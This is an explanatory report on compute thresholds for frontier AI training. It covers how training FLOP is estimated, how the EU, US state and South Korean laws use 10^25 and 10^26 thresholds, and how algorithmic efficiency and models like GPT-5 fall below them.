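# Compute thresholds for frontier AI training: how they define a regulated run, how splitting defeats them, and what could replace them

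## Training compute and why regulators count it

A compute threshold is an amount of computation specified in a law. Training an AI model with more than that amount triggers a duty for the developer or a legal presumption about the model, usually that it could do large-scale harm. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations. A 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump has since revoked, set one of 10^26. Both use computation as a proxy for what a model can do, because developers can count operations early and easily, while testing a model's abilities is slow and happens late.

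### Operations, totals and speeds

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals. Chips often fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a database of notable AI models, counts the fused step as two FLOP, as manufacturers usually do when stating chip performance.

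Total FLOP, which training compute thresholds count, is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Chips in large training runs are slower because they have to wait for memory and for one another. Epoch AI puts their typical performance at 30 to 50 per cent of the peak.

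The training compute totals that recur in the law are 10^23, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Reaching them in a year would take roughly 25, 2,500 and 25,000 A100 chips, running continuously at 40 per cent of peak. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, which is a tenfold increase about every nineteen months. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and that more than 200 had done so by the time of its writing.

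### How a model is made

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure. Training feeds the model data and gradually adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. For a language model, the data come as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Pre-training is the first stage and usually by far the largest. In it, the model learns from a broad range of text or other data. Post-training continues with the same model and includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. After release, the operations used to run the finished model are called inference compute. A single answer takes very little compute, but running a popular model can eventually take far more than training it did.

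Post-training used to take little compute for what it achieved. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1 per cent of pre-training compute, with 14 per cent the largest share they knew of apart from one small robotics model. They cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Erben, Negele and colleagues warn in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, that newer methods have blurred the stages of training and that most companies disclose little about how they divide their compute among them.

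In this report, a training run is one continuous process that updates a model's weights from a given starting point to a saved result. Most finished models take several runs, plus many experimental runs whose results developers don't release. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) gives a rare breakdown of the compute used for the speech model Moshi. Training the final models took less than 4 per cent of the total, while designing the architecture and tuning settings took 71 per cent. Moshi is small by the standards of the companies that thresholds target, so the exact shares may differ for their models.

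### Estimating the total

Developers and outside analysts mostly estimate training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Training compute C, measured in FLOP, is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) explain the factor of 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass, which produces a prediction, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running sum. This takes two operations per parameter, or 2N per token. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, takes about twice as many operations, or 4N per token. The two passes together take about 6N operations per token, or 6ND over D tokens.

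For a model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^9 × (2 × 10^10) = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. One A100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed would take about eleven days to do this.

For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP for that run, close to the 5.76 × 10^23 they state for Gopher, an earlier model whose compute they had set out to match. For Gopher itself (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens), the formula gives 5.0 × 10^23, about an eighth too low. An error of that size matters only for a model close to a legal threshold.

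D counts every token processed in training, so a developer that passes through the same data twice must count the tokens twice. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for any given token, N covers only the active ones. The formula also omits the computation that grows with the length of the input, which was a small part of the total in the models Kaplan and colleagues studied. *SLDBench v2* (2026), a benchmark for methods that discover scaling laws, still uses 6ND to fill in the training compute for 12 of its 30 data collections. The other common way to estimate training compute starts from the number of chips and the hours they ran.

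Training compute appeals to regulators because it combines model size and data size in one number. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this as a reason for using it, since it allows one threshold instead of two. However, very different models can have the same total. The guidelines describe 10^23 FLOP as typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. By the formula, that model would see about 17 trillion tokens. The same compute could train a 29-billion-parameter model on 580 billion tokens. That mix follows the usual rule of thumb for getting the lowest error from a fixed compute budget, which is 20 tokens per parameter. Developers deliberately depart from this rule because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, training a small model for much longer yields a model that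 is cheap to run.

### Scaling laws

Regulators count training compute because it affects what models can do. The evidence comes from scaling laws, which are fitted to many training runs and relate compute to loss, a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with model size and data well chosen, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, so each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by about 11 per cent. This power law held over many orders of magnitude. Lower loss usually brings better performance on practical tasks, though less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers.

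A model's capability also depends on how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that developers, who had mostly been adding parameters, should increase parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. Chinchilla was a quarter the size of Gopher and trained on more than four times the data, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests with about the same number of training FLOP. The scaling laws therefore suggest that capability tends to rise with compute, but two models trained with the same amount can still differ a good deal.

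### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, made the fullest early case for thresholds. Their most important reason is that compute tracks capability, and more capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or if they fail while many people rely on them. They say this reason is also the most disputed.

The remaining reasons are practical. Compute is a single quantity that developers can calculate easily, whereas test scores come in many kinds and go out of date. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, because they plan the model's size and data before committing thousands of chips. This matters for duties such as protecting the weights from theft, which are most useful if they apply during training. Outsiders can also check the figure. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, and can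 confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design.

Training compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run. These estimates are optimistic and cover only the final large run, not staff or experiments. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, though outside estimates put its training at only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The proportion between compute and cost is more useful here than the dollar figures.

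They add that compute is hard to game because, with the architecture and training method fixed, a developer who cuts compute gets a weaker and less concerning model. This seems right for a developer who uses less compute, but it does not cover one who uses just as much and divides it so that no counted part reaches the threshold.

Heim and Koessler conclude that a compute threshold should serve as an initial filter that picks out the few models that deserve a closer look. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each link is loose, so compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Models above the threshold would be subject to notification, testing and risk assessment, and the results would mostly determine which safeguards the developer must keep. Precautions could apply from the start, provided that the developer can drop them if the model turns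 out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler compare this approach to the EU's Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the Union to decide which online platforms must assess their risks, not to measure how harmful those platforms are.

Later writers are more doubtful that training compute is a good proxy for capability, but most still support using it as an initial filter. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, report that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. They recommend using thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, and advise against using them to track a fixed level of ability. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that capability increasingly comes from compute used to run a model, which training thresholds don't count, but still calls thresholds a useful pre-screen.

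### What a threshold has to settle

Regulators cannot apply a threshold such as 10^25 operations until the rule specifies which operations count, which runs are added together, and who is responsible for the total.

Heim and Koessler would count only the operations used in pre-training, because researchers fitted the scaling laws to pre-training and because re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be a heavy burden. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model. Erben and colleagues would by default count all computation that directly contributes to updating the released model's parameters. Whether to count fine-tuning hardly matters if it adds 1 per cent to the total. Including failed experiments would matter much more, since in the Moshi project counting everything would give a figure more than 25 times that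 for the final training alone.

The second question arises because developers build new models from existing ones. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, saves it, and later trains the same weights with another 6 × 10^24. The two runs total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the EU's threshold, though neither run does so alone. Conventions outside the law differ. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, but Epoch AI includes the compute of any pre-trained model used as a component and records fine-tuning separately.

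Responsibility is harder to assign when one company releases a model and another trains it further. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that, under the Commission's approach, the second company is expected to count as the provider of the modified model once it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the second company could add almost 10^25 FLOP, nearly all of the EU's threshold, without becoming responsible for the result under that test.

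## The thresholds in law and what each one defines

The European Union, South Korea and three US states have passed laws that contain a compute threshold. The EU's is 10^25 FLOP, and the other four use 10^26. The legal effect of crossing the threshold also differs. In the US states, a general-purpose model above it is by definition a "frontier model", and its developer has duties regardless of what the model can do. The EU presumes that a model above the threshold is among the most capable, but the company may try to show that it isn't. In South Korea, the threshold is one of three conditions, and a system must meet all three before any duty applies.

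### The European Union

The AI Act sets extra duties for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the Act's text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this class if technical evidence, such as benchmark results, shows that it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities, without prior testing, when the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

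The provider, roughly the company that puts the model on the market under its own name, must then notify the Commission. It must do this without delay, and within two weeks at most, after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The duty to notify can therefore begin well before training ends.

The provider can use the same notification to argue that the model is not as capable as the most advanced ones and so should not be in the class. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the rules, the extra duties apply from when the model meets the threshold, and if the Commission accepts the argument, they stop when the provider is told. A provider that contests the presumption therefore can't safely put off its risk assessment while it waits for a decision.

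The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce Union-wide risks. It must report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The provider also loses the Act's exemptions from documentation duties for openly released models.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the criteria it must take into account, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and training compute. The Commission may also gauge compute by the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training, which would help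 where a provider's count of operations is missing or in doubt.

A second EU threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps identify general-purpose models, all of which have basic duties under the Act. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model is based on generality, which is hard to measure. In its guidelines, the Commission therefore treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative, so the rules may exclude a model above 10^23 FLOP that does one narrow job, or cover a smaller one that is competent at a wide range of tasks.

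The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) states that the guidelines are not legally binding, although the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The 10^25 figure has more legal force than the guidelines because it is in the Act itself.

These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them, including with fines, until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its deadlines, but not those for general-purpose models (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

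The amendment also left the number unchanged, so the threshold was still 10^25 on 27 July 2026. The Commission has faced pressure to raise it. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note, seen by the news service MLex, listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

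Recital 111 of the Act, in the text that Mishcon de Reya publishes, calls the figure an initial threshold that should change as algorithms and hardware improve. The Act measures high-impact capabilities against the best models of the day, but the threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it. In 2023, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about half of GPT-4's estimated total, would have been among the most advanced. The provider of a new model trained with that much compute in 2026 would probably have a good case for rebutting the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. If the Commission leaves the threshold unchanged, it should expect many such cases.

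### The United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first American threshold. It required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order didn't forbid anyone to train or release a model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

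State lawmakers continued to use the same number. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training and to be able to shut the model down. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

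A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed laws modelled on it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that all three apply to foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois compute threshold mirrors the one in the revoked executive order.

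New York's RAISE Act originally combined the 10^26 threshold with a compute cost above $100 million, as SB 1047 had, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version dropped the cost test and adopted California's definition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that it also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed the act on 27 March 2026, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

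The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed to produce general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing power. A company can therefore become a frontier developer on the first day of a training run.

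Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model. It must report any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, to a new state office within 72 hours. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, which the Act defines roughly as a material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to over $1 billion in damage.

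A large frontier developer, meaning one above the revenue line, must also publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. Its release reports must summarise its risk assessments. It must send the state office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months by default, and pay a share of the office's costs.

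A developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP without the revenue to count as a large frontier developer therefore faces modest consequences. Its basic report covers the model's release date, languages, intended uses and similar details, but doesn't have to include training compute, even though the law's threshold is based on it. The section on violations penalizes only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what a smaller company risks by ignoring its duties. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million, which a well-funded start-up with hardly any revenue could afford.

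Illinois passed the third law, SB 315. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* records that it became law on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same definitions as New York's law, but it also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish the findings. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies it as the first US law with such a requirement. The auditor examines whether the developer has followed its framework and the law's other transparency rules. A company that stays below 10^26 never has to hire an auditor, so the audit cannot show that the company counted its compute correctly.

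None of the three state laws keeps the executive order's lower threshold for biological models. The laws cover only foundation models, so they would probably not apply to a model trained on DNA sequences alone, even if its developer used more than 10^26 operations.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree, which the president signed the day before, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) takes the figure from the science ministry's notice on the decree and gives it as a cumulative total of at least 10^26 FLOP. Some English summaries mistakenly state it in operations per second, which is a unit of speed.

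Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains that, besides reaching the compute total, a system must represent the state of the art and have the potential to affect life, safety or fundamental rights widely and significantly before the safety rules apply. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, lists the same criteria.

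A developer above the compute threshold can avoid the duties if its system fails either of the other two conditions. The state-of-the-art condition also addresses a problem with the EU's threshold, which becomes outdated over time. When 10^26 FLOP becomes ordinary, models trained with that much compute will no longer be state of the art and should drop out without anyone amending the decree. The weakness is that a system trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP fails the compute condition and stays out of this class, however advanced or risky it is.

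Developers that meet all three conditions must run a risk management programme throughout the system's life, with assessments by staff independent of the development and business teams. They must report a safety incident to the ministry within 24 hours of learning of it, whereas New York normally allows 72 hours. They must also send the ministry documents on their risk management and incident response within three months of determining that a system meets the criteria.

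Enforcement is light so far. Eichen puts the maximum fine at 30 million won (about $20,000), and the ministry is generally deferring fines for at least the first year. According to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the technical criteria will probably catch very few advanced models.

### A proposed ban

Under all of these laws, a developer that meets certain duties may train a model of any size. A draft international agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025), which no government has adopted, would instead prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of runs of 10^22 FLOP or more. It is meant to stop companies and states from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, before anyone knows how to do so safely.

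The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American and Korean ones. At 20 tokens per parameter, it is enough to train a model of about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. Chinchilla would have been legal but monitored, while GPT-4 probably used about 20 times the permitted compute.

The monitoring line is stricter still. Two or three A100 chips, running for a year at 40 per cent of their peak speed, would perform 10^22 FLOP. Renting them would cost roughly $7,000 at the prices Heim and Koessler used, so a line that low would also cover universities and small companies. The EU and the states use compute as a first filter, where a mistake means some paperwork or an overlooked risk. Scher and colleagues use it for a ban, which has to hold against people who badly want to exceed it. Setting the line low makes sense if the aim is to keep a wide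 margin below the dangerous level.

### Just above the line and just below it

Two nearly identical models illustrate the difference between a presumption and a definition. If a company trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, the formula from the previous section gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP. If it uses 18 trillion tokens instead, the total is 1.08 × 10^25. The second model would be trained on a fifth more data and would probably be slightly better, though few users would notice.

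In the EU, the company must notify the Commission about the larger model, and the extra duties apply unless the Commission accepts its arguments that the model doesn't belong in the class. The smaller model's compute doesn't trigger notification, but the Commission could still designate that model if it matched the best available, perhaps because its developer had found a better training method. The threshold mainly determines who has to make the case, the provider above 10^25 or the Commission below it.

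Suppose a company plans a model with 300 billion parameters. Training it on 50 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and training it on 60 trillion takes 1.08 × 10^26. Once New York's RAISE Act is in effect, the 60-trillion-token version is a frontier model there. The company has duties under the Act even if it proves that this version is harmless, because the definition doesn't mention harm. The 50-trillion-token version brings no duties under the Act, even if it later proves more dangerous, and no official can designate it as a frontier model. Illinois goes a little further by encouraging, but not requiring, developers to report safety incidents with models below the threshold. In South Korea, the 60-trillion-token version would meet one of three conditions and the other version would meet none. Both are far above the EU's threshold.

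At least one well-known model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, falls between the two numbers. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade-press article, cites an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR that training it took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold and well under half of the others.

A definition gives certainty. A company that can count its operations knows whether its model is covered, and the state needs no experts to decide. But any model the definition wrongly includes or leaves out stays that way until the legislature changes the law. A presumption allows corrections in both directions, but only if the Commission has the staff and evidence to judge capability case by case, which a compute threshold was supposed to make unnecessary. A developer also gains less by staying just below the threshold under the EU's rules, because the Commission can still designate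 its model, whereas under a definition a model at 99 per cent of the threshold is as free of duties as a tiny one.

### The thresholds side by side

The table shows the law as of early October 2026. Each figure is the total number of operations used in training, counted in FLOP for the EU and South Korea and in integer or floating-point operations for the American rules.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | Effect of crossing it | Other tests | Who can change the number |
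|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities; provider must notify and may rebut | Commission can designate models below the line | Commission, by delegated act |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | In use; not legally binding | Indication that a model is general-purpose | Must generate language, or images or video from text | Commission |
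| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Definition of a frontier model | Revenue above $500 million for heavier duties | Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | In effect from 1 January 2027 | Definition of a frontier model | Same revenue test | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | In effect from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Definition of a frontier model | Same revenue test | Legislature |
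| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 | In force since 22 January 2026; fines generally deferred | One of three conditions for safety duties | State of the art; wide and significant potential impact | Government, by presidential decree |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence data | Revoked January 2025 | Duty to report to the federal government | None for the general line | Commerce Secretary, while in force |
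| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Vetoed September 2024 | Would have defined a covered model | Training cost above $100 million | State agency, from 2027 |
| Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | 10^24; monitoring from 10^22 | Proposal only | Ban on training | None needed for the ban | Not in force |

The last column may matter as much as the first. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the EU's threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a kind of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. South Korea's government can amend its decree without a new vote in parliament. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that the Act sets the duties and the decree, notices and guidelines fill in the details, so technical figures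 can change at those lower levels.

The American states have kept the compute threshold in the statute. In New York, the new office can make rules to implement the Act, but that power probably doesn't extend to changing a definition. It can recommend changes in an annual report, starting in January 2028. The Illinois agency's first report with recommendations is due a year later. In California, the Department of Technology will review the definitions every year from 2027 and advise the legislature. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state agency set the threshold itself.

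This is slow compared with the growth of training runs. If training compute keeps growing 4.4-fold a year, a threshold of 10^26 will cover roughly the same kind of model in any given month that 10^25 covered nineteen months earlier. At that rate, compute would grow about fourteenfold between Governor Hochul's signature and the New York office's first report. Even so, the revenue test will limit the heavier state duties to a small number of companies. The EU's extra duties have no revenue test, so the Commission has more reason to change its threshold than any of the three states, and it can do so more easily.

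## How well training compute identifies the most capable models

Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm. These tendencies are the basis for a fixed compute threshold, but they aren't enough to show that it will catch the most dangerous models, because a law applies to individual models and its threshold stays the same while training methods change.

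### Compute and capability

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), Cohere's primer for policymakers, summarises her argument that compute is only one of the things that make a model good. Developers can also improve a model by removing duplicate or low-quality text from its training data, fine-tuning it to follow instructions, or giving it tools and a way to look things up. Some of the biggest advances came from new architectures, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

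The primer supports this with examples of small models that outperform large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. On a public leaderboard of open models, those with fewer than 13 billion parameters consistently matched or outperformed larger ones.

These comparisons are by size, though, and a small model trained on enough data can take more compute than a large one. The Falcon example still holds when the models are compared by compute. Training Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND formula, about five times the 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama-3 8B. But Llama-3 came out seven months later, and both models are well below 10^25 FLOP. The example shows that compute can misrank ordinary models from different dates, but it provides little evidence about the most advanced models, which the thresholds are meant to cover.

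Training compute has become a less reliable guide to which language models are most capable. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, claimed that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. By the following year this was no longer true. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, yet most of the best models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat them.

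Outsiders can't test the link between training compute and capability very well on the leading models, because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it believed took at least 10^25 FLOP, but it rates only nine of those estimates as high-precision. It inferred many of the others from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when checked against models with known totals. Using those estimates as evidence for the relationship between compute and scores would be circular, because the method relies on that relationship. Epoch AI also lists 22 models that probably took less than 10^25 FLOP but that it couldn't rule out.

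### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Because of these gains in algorithmic efficiency, a fixed amount of compute produces a better model every year. Heim and Koessler don't consider this circumvention, since it comes from gradual progress across the field, but it similarly allows more capable models to be trained below a fixed threshold.

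How fast efficiency improves is very uncertain. Erben and colleagues note that experiments at the scale of the largest models are too expensive to run and that breakthroughs often come suddenly. They put the growth in training compute at four- to fivefold a year and think efficiency has grown more slowly, though they say the measurements are poor.

Suppose that efficiency triples every year, and take the capability that 10^26 FLOP buys today. After one year, a developer needs a third as much compute to match it, and after two years a ninth:

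10^26 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

If training efficiency triples each year, a model that only just meets California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP today could be matched in two years with about a ninth of that compute, just above the EU's threshold. Matching it would take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP if efficiency doubles each year, or about 6 × 10^24 if it quadruples, which is below both thresholds. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate, but at any of these rates, a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP would stop covering new models of that capability well within two years.

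The gains also come less evenly than yearly rates suggest. A new training method can deliver several years' worth at once, as seems to have happened between late 2024 and the summer of 2025.

### GPT-5

GPT-5 was one of the best models in the world when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Each earlier generation of GPT had taken roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing this pattern would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training.

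The reason was a change in post-training, which had until then taken about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. Around September 2024, developers learned to use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale to make "reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that this lets a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold and get the same performance. For example, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new post-training would match $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the old kind. The size of the saving depends on the benchmark, and Epoch AI had limited data.

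OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experimental compute and training data to do so, and was under pressure from Anthropic, whose models were better at coding. GPT-4.5 had been disappointing at coding, and an Epoch AI analyst told Transformer he believed OpenAI thought it was worse at this than an Anthropic model that was already out.

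GPT-5's training compute is estimated at about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that estimate is right, the total is more than six times the EU's threshold but a third below the American and South Korean ones, and GPT-5 would not have been a frontier model under New York's law if the law had been in force in August 2025. The law requires frontier developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. OpenAI might still have been a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but it would not have had to publish a report for GPT-5.

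Outsiders can't say with confidence whether even GPT-4.5 crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts it below, at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with low precision. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that the training run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, so at 40 per cent of that speed the run would total between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The list's figure is also hard to reconcile with the finding that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5, if GPT-5 really took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

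OpenAI knows its own compute figures, so it could easily apply the law to itself. A state office that doesn't receive those figures would have to rely on outside information, much as Epoch AI does.

GPT-5 may be a temporary exception. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and further growth would then noticeably raise the total. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. That would bring OpenAI's best model back above 10^26, but the next change in training method could bring it below that level again.

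### Where some open-weight models fall

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer often publishes the number of training tokens too. Anyone can then estimate the model's training compute with the 6ND formula. The table gives these estimates for six models from 2024 and 2025. Most of them leave out post-training.

| Model | Parameters active per token | Training tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
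|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion | About 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | About 15 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | About 30 billion | About 15 trillion | About 3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | Not published | 3 to 6 × 10^24 | No | No |

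The totals for Llama, Nemotron and Qwen come from Epoch AI. The figure for gpt-oss-120b is calculated from the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI says training took. It depends on whether the chips worked with 16-bit numbers or with 8-bit ones, which they process twice as fast.

The two models above the EU's threshold both date from 2024 and use all their parameters for every token. The three newest, from 2025, are mixture-of-experts models and fall well below the threshold. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, as a recent example of developers getting more capability from less compute. They report that about a fifth of its compute went to post-training, which brings the total to around 4 × 10^24, still less than half of the EU's threshold.

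A newer model of the same shape, with 37 billion active parameters, would need about 45 trillion training tokens to reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold and 450 trillion to reach the 10^26 threshold. The first figure is feasible, since by the formula gpt-oss-120b was trained on between 100 and 200 trillion tokens.

### Capability and harm

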